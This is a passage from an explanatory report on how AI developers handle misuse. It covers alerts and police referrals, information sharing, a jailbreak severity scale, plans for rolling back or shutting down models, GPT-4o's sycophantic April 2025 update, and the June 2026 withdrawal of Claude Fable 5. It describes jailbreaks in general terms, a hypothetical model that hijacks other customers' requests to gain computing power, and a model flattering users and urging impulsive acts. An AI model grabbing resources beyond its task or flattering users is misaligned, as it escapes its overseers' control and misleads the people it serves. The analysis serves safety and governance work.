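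Developers can sometimes tell a relative instead. California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027, includes requirements on parental alerts and crisis referrals. OpenAI already sends alerts, but researchers at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, found them unreliable. The researchers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, yet the supposed parents received only a handful of alerts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Alerts also don't help when the parent is contributing to the teenager's distress.

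In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Neither measure involves anyone outside the company.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and an update every six months. It has not said which figures it will include. To judge OpenAI's threshold for referring cases to the police, readers would need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many they referred and how often the police found no danger. OpenAI can supply the last figure only if the police tell it what happened.

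### Sharing between developers

A user banned by one developer can move to another, and a tip to the police doesn't warn the second developer. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, the attacker had also left traces on Roblox, a gaming platform, and on a gore website. Combined with the ChatGPT conversations, these traces might have looked more alarming than the conversations did alone. But to combine them, companies would have had to exchange the names of people they suspected because of private or semi-private writing.

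Companies find it easier to share technical information. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and a threat might be a method attackers use to disguise their requests. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often a warning from one member has helped another.

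To fight cybercrime, companies exchange technical indicators such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malware. Anthropic shared such indicators after it stopped a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In *The Criminalization of AI*, aicentral quotes Anthropic's statement and fears that AI companies will police their customers for political reasons. This objection is stronger against sharing users' names than against sharing the address of a server that distributes malware.

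Child protection offers a model for sharing information that reveals little about users. Services can check uploads against a shared database of fingerprints of known abuse images without exchanging lists of customers. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also commissioned guidance on how to respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse to an AI system, and published it through the Tech Coalition, an industry body.

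The law limits what else companies can exchange:

- The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids the services it covers to give the content of messages to others without consent. It allows disclosure to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. How far it covers chatbots is unsettled.
- EU data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits the data to what is necessary.
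- Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree that none of them will serve a particular customer.
- A US law of 2015 gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks, provided they removed unrelated personal data. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. It was written for hacking and would not cover a list of users banned for violent chats.

A shared list of banned users would also spread mistakes. A security tester wrongly banned by one developer can still use a competitor's model, but with a shared list the tester might lose access to every company's models and have to appeal to each one. Developers can avoid much of this harm by sharing the method of misuse and letting each company check its own logs. Sharing jailbreaks requires more care, because a working one is dangerous if it leaks before every developer has blocked it.

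### Anthropic's promises to the US government

On 30 June 2026, the day the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify the appropriate officials. It said it would share the safeguards it builds in response so that the government can test them, and send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised to join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House had ordered earlier that month.

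Anthropic did not say how quickly it would notify officials or what makes a jailbreak "significant". It is working on a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could help define "significant". The draft scale scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. A jailbreak that takes days of expert work and yields only information already available from weaker models would score low, while one that works at the first attempt, helps with many kinds of attack and is circulating online would score high.

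Such a scale would also make it harder for a company to play down a weakness or for a government to overreact to one. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued during the Fable dispute that the government needs a "rational, predictable, and institutionalized process" for assessing jailbreaks. The draft scale doesn't yet provide one, because the developer and the government could still give the same jailbreak different scores. They would need to agree in advance who sets the score and how soon the developer must report a high one. Anthropic offers Fable 5 worldwide but made these promises only to the US government, so other governments would need their own agreement.

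## Planning and carrying out a rollback or withdrawal

Reporting a user to the police or a government leaves the model running. If others can copy the method of misuse, or the model itself has gone wrong, the developer has to restrict the model, roll it back or withdraw it, often before it knows the cause. In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out a detailed plan for this in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They adapted much of the plan from how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins.

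Later proposals address two gaps in the plan. The UK government called for dry runs four weeks later, and Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could help a developer decide when it must withdraw a model.

### From limits on users to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five groups and expect developers to combine them. The last column lists the cases each group suits best.

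| Group | Examples | Most useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups; keep access only for an approved list | The developer knows who is dangerous, or at least who is safe |
| Limits on the amount of use | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users, or apps built on the model | The harm grows with volume, as with disinformation |
| Limits on abilities and features | Reset long conversations; switch off fine-tuning; stop the model from setting its own sub-goals; retrain it to remove an ability | One ability causes the danger |
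| Limits on purpose | Forbid high-stakes uses; offer narrower versions built for one task; cut off outside tools | Failure is dangerous only in some settings |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model; cut power to its servers; destroy it; forbid its return until independent reviewers approve | Narrower measures have failed, or nobody knows what is wrong |

Retraining is not a fully reliable way to remove an ability from a model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without deleting the knowledge behind them, so a new jailbreak may bring the ability back.

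A developer needs to prepare the approved list before an emergency so that it can cut off the general public and still serve emergency services and power companies. Without the list, staff have to decide during the emergency which customers are essential. *Deployment corrections* gives an example in which someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by methods that would also work for a dangerous one. The developer calls an emergency meeting, leaves safety-critical customers on the current model and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. The customers on the list still have access to a dangerous model, so the list should be short and their accounts hard to steal.

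### Shutting down in an emergency

O'Brien and colleagues cite the emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts as precedents for shutting down AI models. These shutdowns stop the system before a fault can become a catastrophe, and people look for the cause afterwards. People in a stopped lift are usually safe, but a hospital's software may need the model that was shut down, so the safety of an AI shutdown depends on how good the customers' fallbacks are.

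O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this kind of emergency with an extreme scenario. A user asks a model with internet access to develop a drug against all viruses. To get more computing power, the model hijacks other customers' requests to other copies of it. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the model's answers are unrelated to the question, rising to 30% an hour later. The company's system automatically cuts off everyone except a few essential customers if users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

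By 5 a.m. the security staff have concluded that someone has hacked the requests, though they don't yet suspect the model. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the plan and shuts the model down completely without further approval. When tests later show that the model was responsible, the company refuses to restore any earlier version until it has checked that version for the same tendency.

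In this scenario, a trigger can easily come too late, because only about one in ten of the irrelevant answers reaches a person who can complain. The rest go straight into other software. If 15% of all answers are irrelevant, complaints about them can't exceed 1.5% of all answers. Complaints would reach the 3% limit only if 30% of answers were irrelevant and everyone who saw one complained. The company should instead count complaints as a share of the answers that people see. If people also see one in ten of the normal answers, then with 15% of answers irrelevant, the limit would trip once one in five affected users complained.

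A more sensitive trigger will also cause more false alarms. If a system checks once an hour and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will shut down a healthy model about nine times a year. Requiring two alarms in a row would make false shutdowns very rare if the errors were independent, but it would delay a real shutdown by an hour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for gentle measures, such as stricter filtering, and high thresholds for shutdown. They also warn that staff who see too many false alarms stop treating alarms as emergencies.

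### What to build before release

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Preparation largely determines how well the other three go, because a fallback takes time to build.

For a rollback, the developer needs an earlier version that it can run. This requires the old weights, the matching classifiers, the software that connects the model to tools, and servers to run it all on. Switching servers to the old version also takes time. If a model runs on 10,000 servers, and engineers switch 500 at a time and check each batch for half an hour, the rollback takes ten hours. Sending a small share of ordinary traffic to the old version would show that it still works and give engineers a running deployment to expand.

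The developer should also choose a fallback in case the earlier version has the same weakness. A less capable model is the obvious choice, but some customers may do better with ordinary software or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on these arrangements and write them into their contracts. They add that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the use of AI from the start may be wiser than relying on a fallback.

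A developer that can switch off single features may not need a full rollback. If attackers depend on a model's ability to run code, for example, the developer can disable that feature and leave the rest of the service running. Each switch has to work on every route to the model, because attackers will move to the API if the switch covers only the developer's app.

Cloud hosts need the same preparation. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who has access to each model, who holds its weights and where it runs, and to make sure partner companies adopt the same tools and procedures. The agreement with each host should name a contact who is available at night and set a deadline for disabling a model. A withdrawal is complete only when every host has finished, so if the developer needs two hours and one host needs two days, attackers who find that host can keep using the model there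 until the two days are up.

Contracts can also give a company a reason to bring back a dangerous model too early. Companies often promise business customers a minimum level of availability, and a 99.9% promise allows only about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. A one-day withdrawal would break that promise and might entitle customers to refunds. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies and that developers settle the refund terms in advance, perhaps with future credit for individual subscribers and money for businesses that lose income. Customers have reason to insist on compensation, because an exception without it would leave them to bear the whole cost of the developer's mistake.

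### Who may stop the model, and who may restart it

O'Brien and colleagues recommend placing the whole process under one clear owner, such as a security operations centre staffed around the clock. They describe how other industries divide authority but don't recommend a particular division. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop production. Amazon's customer-support staff can similarly withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects.

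Restarting can be much harder than stopping. When a participant in a Covid-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. But AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to resume one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such a process can be cumbersome.

A developer could borrow from both examples. The security lead on duty could have the power to restrict or suspend a model for a few hours, and an executive would have to confirm anything longer. Before the model is restarted, someone who did not build the fix and is not responsible for the product's revenue would have to agree. The developer should also name deputies, because emergencies happen at weekends. Limiting the initial suspension to a few hours reduces the harm from a mistake and may make junior staff more willing to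 act.

A company may not follow its written plan when a shutdown would cost millions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automating some steps, penalising companies that ignore their plans, and having governments require such plans, as they do for nuclear and chemical plants.

They also want developers to train staff on likely and severe emergencies. Dry runs go further because they test the rollback itself. A useful dry run would measure the time from the alarm to the decision, and from the decision until the last server is rolled back. It would also show which customers' software breaks on the older version. At least one dry run should take place while the chief executive is unreachable.

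### When a jailbreak is serious enough

Developers can't withdraw a model whenever someone finds a jailbreak, because testers find them in nearly every model. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI also developed one for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

Jailbreaks may be impossible to prevent completely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so better safeguards are still worth having. But developers can't withdraw a model after every jailbreak, because they would soon have none left to sell.

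Anthropic has drafted a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for separating serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low or zero score | High score |
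|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One software flaw | Many different targets and attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
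| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking and ease of weaponization concerns expertise in prompting, so a jailbreak that is very hard to reproduce may still give a skilled hacker something new. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker who has to find the one working program among ten failures still needs an expert's judgement.

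If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but never lower. Anthropic says they might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one especially dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't repair the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

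Anthropic's examples cover both ends of the scale. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a publicly shared prompt disabling a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a basic database attack of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

The rule against lowering the level stops a company from overriding an inconvenient result at the last step, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes beforehand. Adding the scores also has a drawback, because a jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is narrow and hard to find may receive the same total as one that helps a little, works widely and is already public. A government worried about skilled foreign hackers would probably fear the first one more. Raising the level can correct this, but only if the assessor chooses to do so.

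### The same output, a different score

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating can change over time. Log4Shell is a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that very many programs use to record their activity, and it became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems. If a jailbroken model produces the same output today, the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

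The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the same difficulty more generally. A hacking ability that counts as advanced today may become a routine part of defence, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. A developer that ties a withdrawal to a CJS level should therefore rate the jailbreak again whenever the circumstances change. The level can also rise quickly. A jailbreak that a researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score as soon as someone posts it online.

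The moving baseline creates a problem when several companies' models share a weakness. Each company can point out that attackers would get the same help elsewhere, so each rates its own jailbreak as minor and none acts. This argument is sound for one company on its own, since withdrawing one model out of five would hardly slow an attacker, but it fails for all five together. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, companies and regulators hold emergency meetings to decide whether other models should also be withdrawn.

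Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's scale doesn't account for what a model can access. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with control of a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has a similar weakness. US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines until the government's cybersecurity agency replaced that approach with one also based on whether attackers are using the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. This is a reason for developers to act on each product separately, for example by switching off the agent while leaving the chatbot online.

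The newsletter also argues that outsiders are unlikely to trust a scale that developers maintain for their own models. It proposes giving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Its author has a stake in this proposal because he is a founding member of OWASP's project to score AI vulnerabilities. The concern is still reasonable, since a developer that decides both the score and the response can avoid a withdrawal by adjusting either.

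Anthropic hopes a shared standard will help developers decide which jailbreaks to deal with first, but each developer still has to specify what it will do at each level. It might repair a CJS-1 jailbreak in the next routine update, restrict the affected feature at CJS-3, and withdraw the model at CJS-4 unless it can show within hours that a narrower measure works. The jailbreak in the invented case was public, easy to use and effective for almost any request about hacking, so it would score high on three axes. Its score on the fourth depends on whether free models could write the same attack code. If they could, withdrawing the model would achieve little.

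The scale covers only cybersecurity. A developer needs separate triggers for biological weapons, and for a model that misbehaves without anyone having attacked it.

### Carrying out the decision

When an alarm goes off, staff first have to find out whether it is real, since it may be a mistake or come from testers the company hired. They should save the logs and record exactly which versions of the model and its safeguards were running, because a repair can make the original fault impossible to reproduce. Their first report should separate what they have observed from what they only suspect.

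O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which removes the cause. Closing an account may be enough to contain one user's attempt to design a pathogen. If the design is already circulating, the developer can no longer contain that incident, but it can still stop the next person by limiting access to users on the approved list. Remediation takes longer because the developer has to repair the model or its safeguards and check that the repair hasn't created a new fault.

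As with bans, waiting is sometimes better than acting at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security teams sometimes leave attackers in place for a while to study them. Doing the same with an AI model would be reckless if each further answer could help someone build a weapon.

The developer should first notify customers whose service failures could endanger people, ideally by phone, so that they can switch to their fallback before the model becomes unavailable. Other businesses come next, and an email and a public announcement may be enough for individual subscribers. A useful notice would include the affected versions, the time of the change, the replacement and the date of the next update. It can leave out how the jailbreak works, since publishing that would attract more attackers.

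### Conditions for bringing a model back

O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. They recommend extensive tests, ideally involving outsiders. If the developer can't find a reliable fix, it may have to retire the model permanently.

It helps to write down the conditions for restoring access in advance of an emergency, when nobody is yet losing money. At a minimum, the original attack and close variants of it should fail, and ordinary requests should still work. If testers try 300 randomly chosen variants of a jailbreak and none succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%. But an attacker who tries 1,000 variants at a 1% success rate can still expect about ten successes. Real attackers also learn from each failure, which a random sample does not capture. The developer could therefore restore access in steps,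 starting with a small share of users, and keep the withdrawal procedure ready.

The company should then review the incident to find the root cause and learn why its earlier risk assessment missed it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest including outside auditors or even competitors, because competitors understand the technology. Competitors may also have the same fault in their own models, but few companies will want to show them the evidence.

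### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is unusually well documented, though almost entirely by the company. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

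The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

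Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically name sycophancy, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' warnings and released the update. But the A/B test partly measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so the model could be expected to do well on it.

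OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as it should; late that night, it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation |
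| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to the previous version |
| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete, after around 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix while it prepared the full rollback. The rollback took a day, even though the company ran the service itself and had replaced the old version only days earlier. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A day is acceptable for a model that flatters people, but it would be far too long during a wave of cyberattacks, and the developer would have to switch off features or limit access while the rollback was under way.

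Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it committed to announcing such updates in future. Announcements also help with detection, because users who know about an update can connect a sudden change in behaviour with it.

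OpenAI does not say who ordered the rollback or how many complaints led to it. The case is limited as evidence about misuse because the fault was in the model, and any user could notice it and complain. OpenAI also knew that the previous version behaved better, whereas a jailbreak often works on older versions too.

### Two narrower measures

X limited Grok's image editing in January 2026 after complaints about sexualised pictures, but kept the rest of Grok available. Restricting one feature works well when that feature causes most of the harm. It also stops people who aren't deterred by the threat of suspension.

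In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an internally deployed model. A developer can pause such a model without breaking customers' products or paying refunds, so it can act on weaker evidence. But outsiders will usually learn of the pause only if the company tells them. O'Brien and colleagues designed their plan for models that customers already use, but a company whose staff rely on an unreleased model also needs to specify what would trigger a pause of that model and name who would decide on it.

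### What a rollback can't undo

Nobody can recall model weights that others have downloaded or stolen. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan for this reason. Even a developer that has kept full control of its model can't take back the model's outputs. Attackers keep any malware the model wrote for them, and competitors keep any models they trained on its outputs.

Withdrawing a model also disrupts customers who depend on it, especially those who no longer maintain their older systems. Some will switch to a competitor, whose safeguards may be worse. O'Brien and colleagues fear that careful companies will therefore lose business to careless ones, and suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to offset the loss. Shared rules on when to withdraw a model would help most when several companies' models have the same weakness, because no company would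 have to act alone.

An older model may also be easier to misuse. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer jailbreak requests than its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Because Sol is less capable, rolling back to it would probably reduce the risk from attacks that need Astra's full ability. But it could increase the risk from simpler attacks, which Sol can also carry out, unless OpenAI put stronger classifiers around Sol before moving all users to it.

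## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 under a US government order because of a jailbreak that few outsiders have seen and that the company considered minor. The model had been available for three days, and it stayed offline for about 18 days. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, by contrast, was voluntary and addressed a fault that any user could notice.

### From the release to the order

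Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5, which went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Fable's abilities were similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release in April. The company was willing to release Fable because it trusted the new safeguards. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The US government, AISI and private firms helped test the safeguards.

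A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported to the administration that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards.

The table gives the sequence in US Eastern time. Much of it comes from unnamed people on one side or the other.

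| Time | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about its report; at least five other companies also call by Friday morning | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
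| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign that officials considered the export of Fable a threat. The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", referring to chief executive Dario Amodei (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, it could hardly have fixed the jailbreak, because nobody can train and test a new classifier in that time.

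Amazon has not confirmed its role. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, and President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, so the report is harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor.

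### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The order was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a rule first, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that no review by other departments was required either (S&P Global, 2026). The government could therefore act within a day of Amazon's call.

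Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement applied inside the US because of the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic would have needed a licence to give access to a Canadian programmer in Seattle on a temporary visa, just as it would for one in Toronto.

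Anthropic could have blocked connections from abroad, but foreign nationals in the US would still have had access, which would have violated the order. The block would also have cut off American citizens who were travelling abroad. To apply the order to individual users, Anthropic needed to know each user's citizenship and often their immigration status, because the rules exempt lawful permanent residents. It had no reliable way to check either in real time.

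Business customers made compliance harder. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the controls could reach API calls made by internal tools and automated agents. A foreign employee might trigger such a call without logging in to Claude. Anthropic would have had to rely on every customer to find these cases, and it faced penalties if they missed any. Switching both models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

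### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for that fear. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

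There is also a more basic objection, which is that using Fable may not count as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights and code stay on the server. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In June 2026, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power.

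The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through its answers, as Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how the export regulations treat software. Giving a program's compiled version to a foreign national in the US is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

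The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer might count as controlled technology, for example if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This theory avoids the question of whether using a model amounts to receiving it, because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not identify any such items. On these arguments, the order looked vulnerable in court. The EU's power to order a withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act is at least written for AI models.

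### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, then the usual fallback for requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. People using the chat app could choose another model, but companies whose software called Fable by name had to find and redirect those calls. National Law Review also advised them to check model names, aliases and routing rules, since some systems switch to the newest model automatically and a firm could have come to depend on Fable without deciding to.

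One customer, Legion, sued the US government. Legion is a San Jose start-up that makes software for drafting court documents, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion told a federal court in Washington on 23 June that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI cannot make up the lost time. Litigants have reason to describe their losses in strong terms, and Legion could have had Fable for at most three days before the shutdown. Still, the case shows that a model can become part of another firm's product almost at once.

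The Glasswing partners arguably had a stronger complaint, because they lost access on the same night as everyone else even though Anthropic had already vetted them. A jailbreak of Fable also made no difference to what they could do, since Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards.

Lutnick might have included Mythos because of a separate worry. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that the report had a single source and that, according to Anthropic, the government had never raised the issue.

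### The dispute over severity

Anthropic's first public account, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a demonstration in which the jailbreak was used to find a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. This made the finding more serious than the first statement had suggested.

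Anthropic then gave the same work to other models and says that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If this is right, an attacker gained nothing by defeating Fable's safeguards, and the jailbreak would get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial interest in returning Fable to the market.

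Some outside experts support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised on international export controls, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had obtained help that defenders need from any AI model.

On 15 June, Moussouris and dozens of other security specialists published an open letter calling on the administration to "Free Fable". They accepted that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that they "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The other signatories may not have seen the report, so their letter is better evidence of what competing tools can do than of what Amazon found.

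The government has explained its view only in part. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. Sacks wrote that both the "trusted partner" who reported the jailbreak and the government considered it serious. He found it hard to see how Anthropic could promote Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation and then play down a way around its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. In July, Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role. S&P Global does not report any findings from the evaluation.

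Anthropic and the government seem to have been judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained, which weaker models could match. Officials apparently feared what the same technique might obtain from a more capable model. Tests on Haiku cannot settle that question; someone would have to apply the technique to Fable on much harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not publicly shown otherwise. Anthropic therefore has the stronger argument about Amazon's findings, while the officials' wider fear remains possible but unsupported.

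A different finding could have given the government a stronger case. Shortly before the order, the head of AISI's red team, which is hired to attack models, reportedly spoke of "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats this from SiliconANGLE. According to CNAS, AISI did develop one, but Anthropic wrote on both 12 and 30 June that nobody had found one. The organisations may define the term differently, or AISI may not have finished its work by then. Either way, outsiders could not tell how secure Fable was when the government ordered its removal.

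### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions could use the model again. The exemption also covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Because the department named organisations, nobody had to check each person's nationality.

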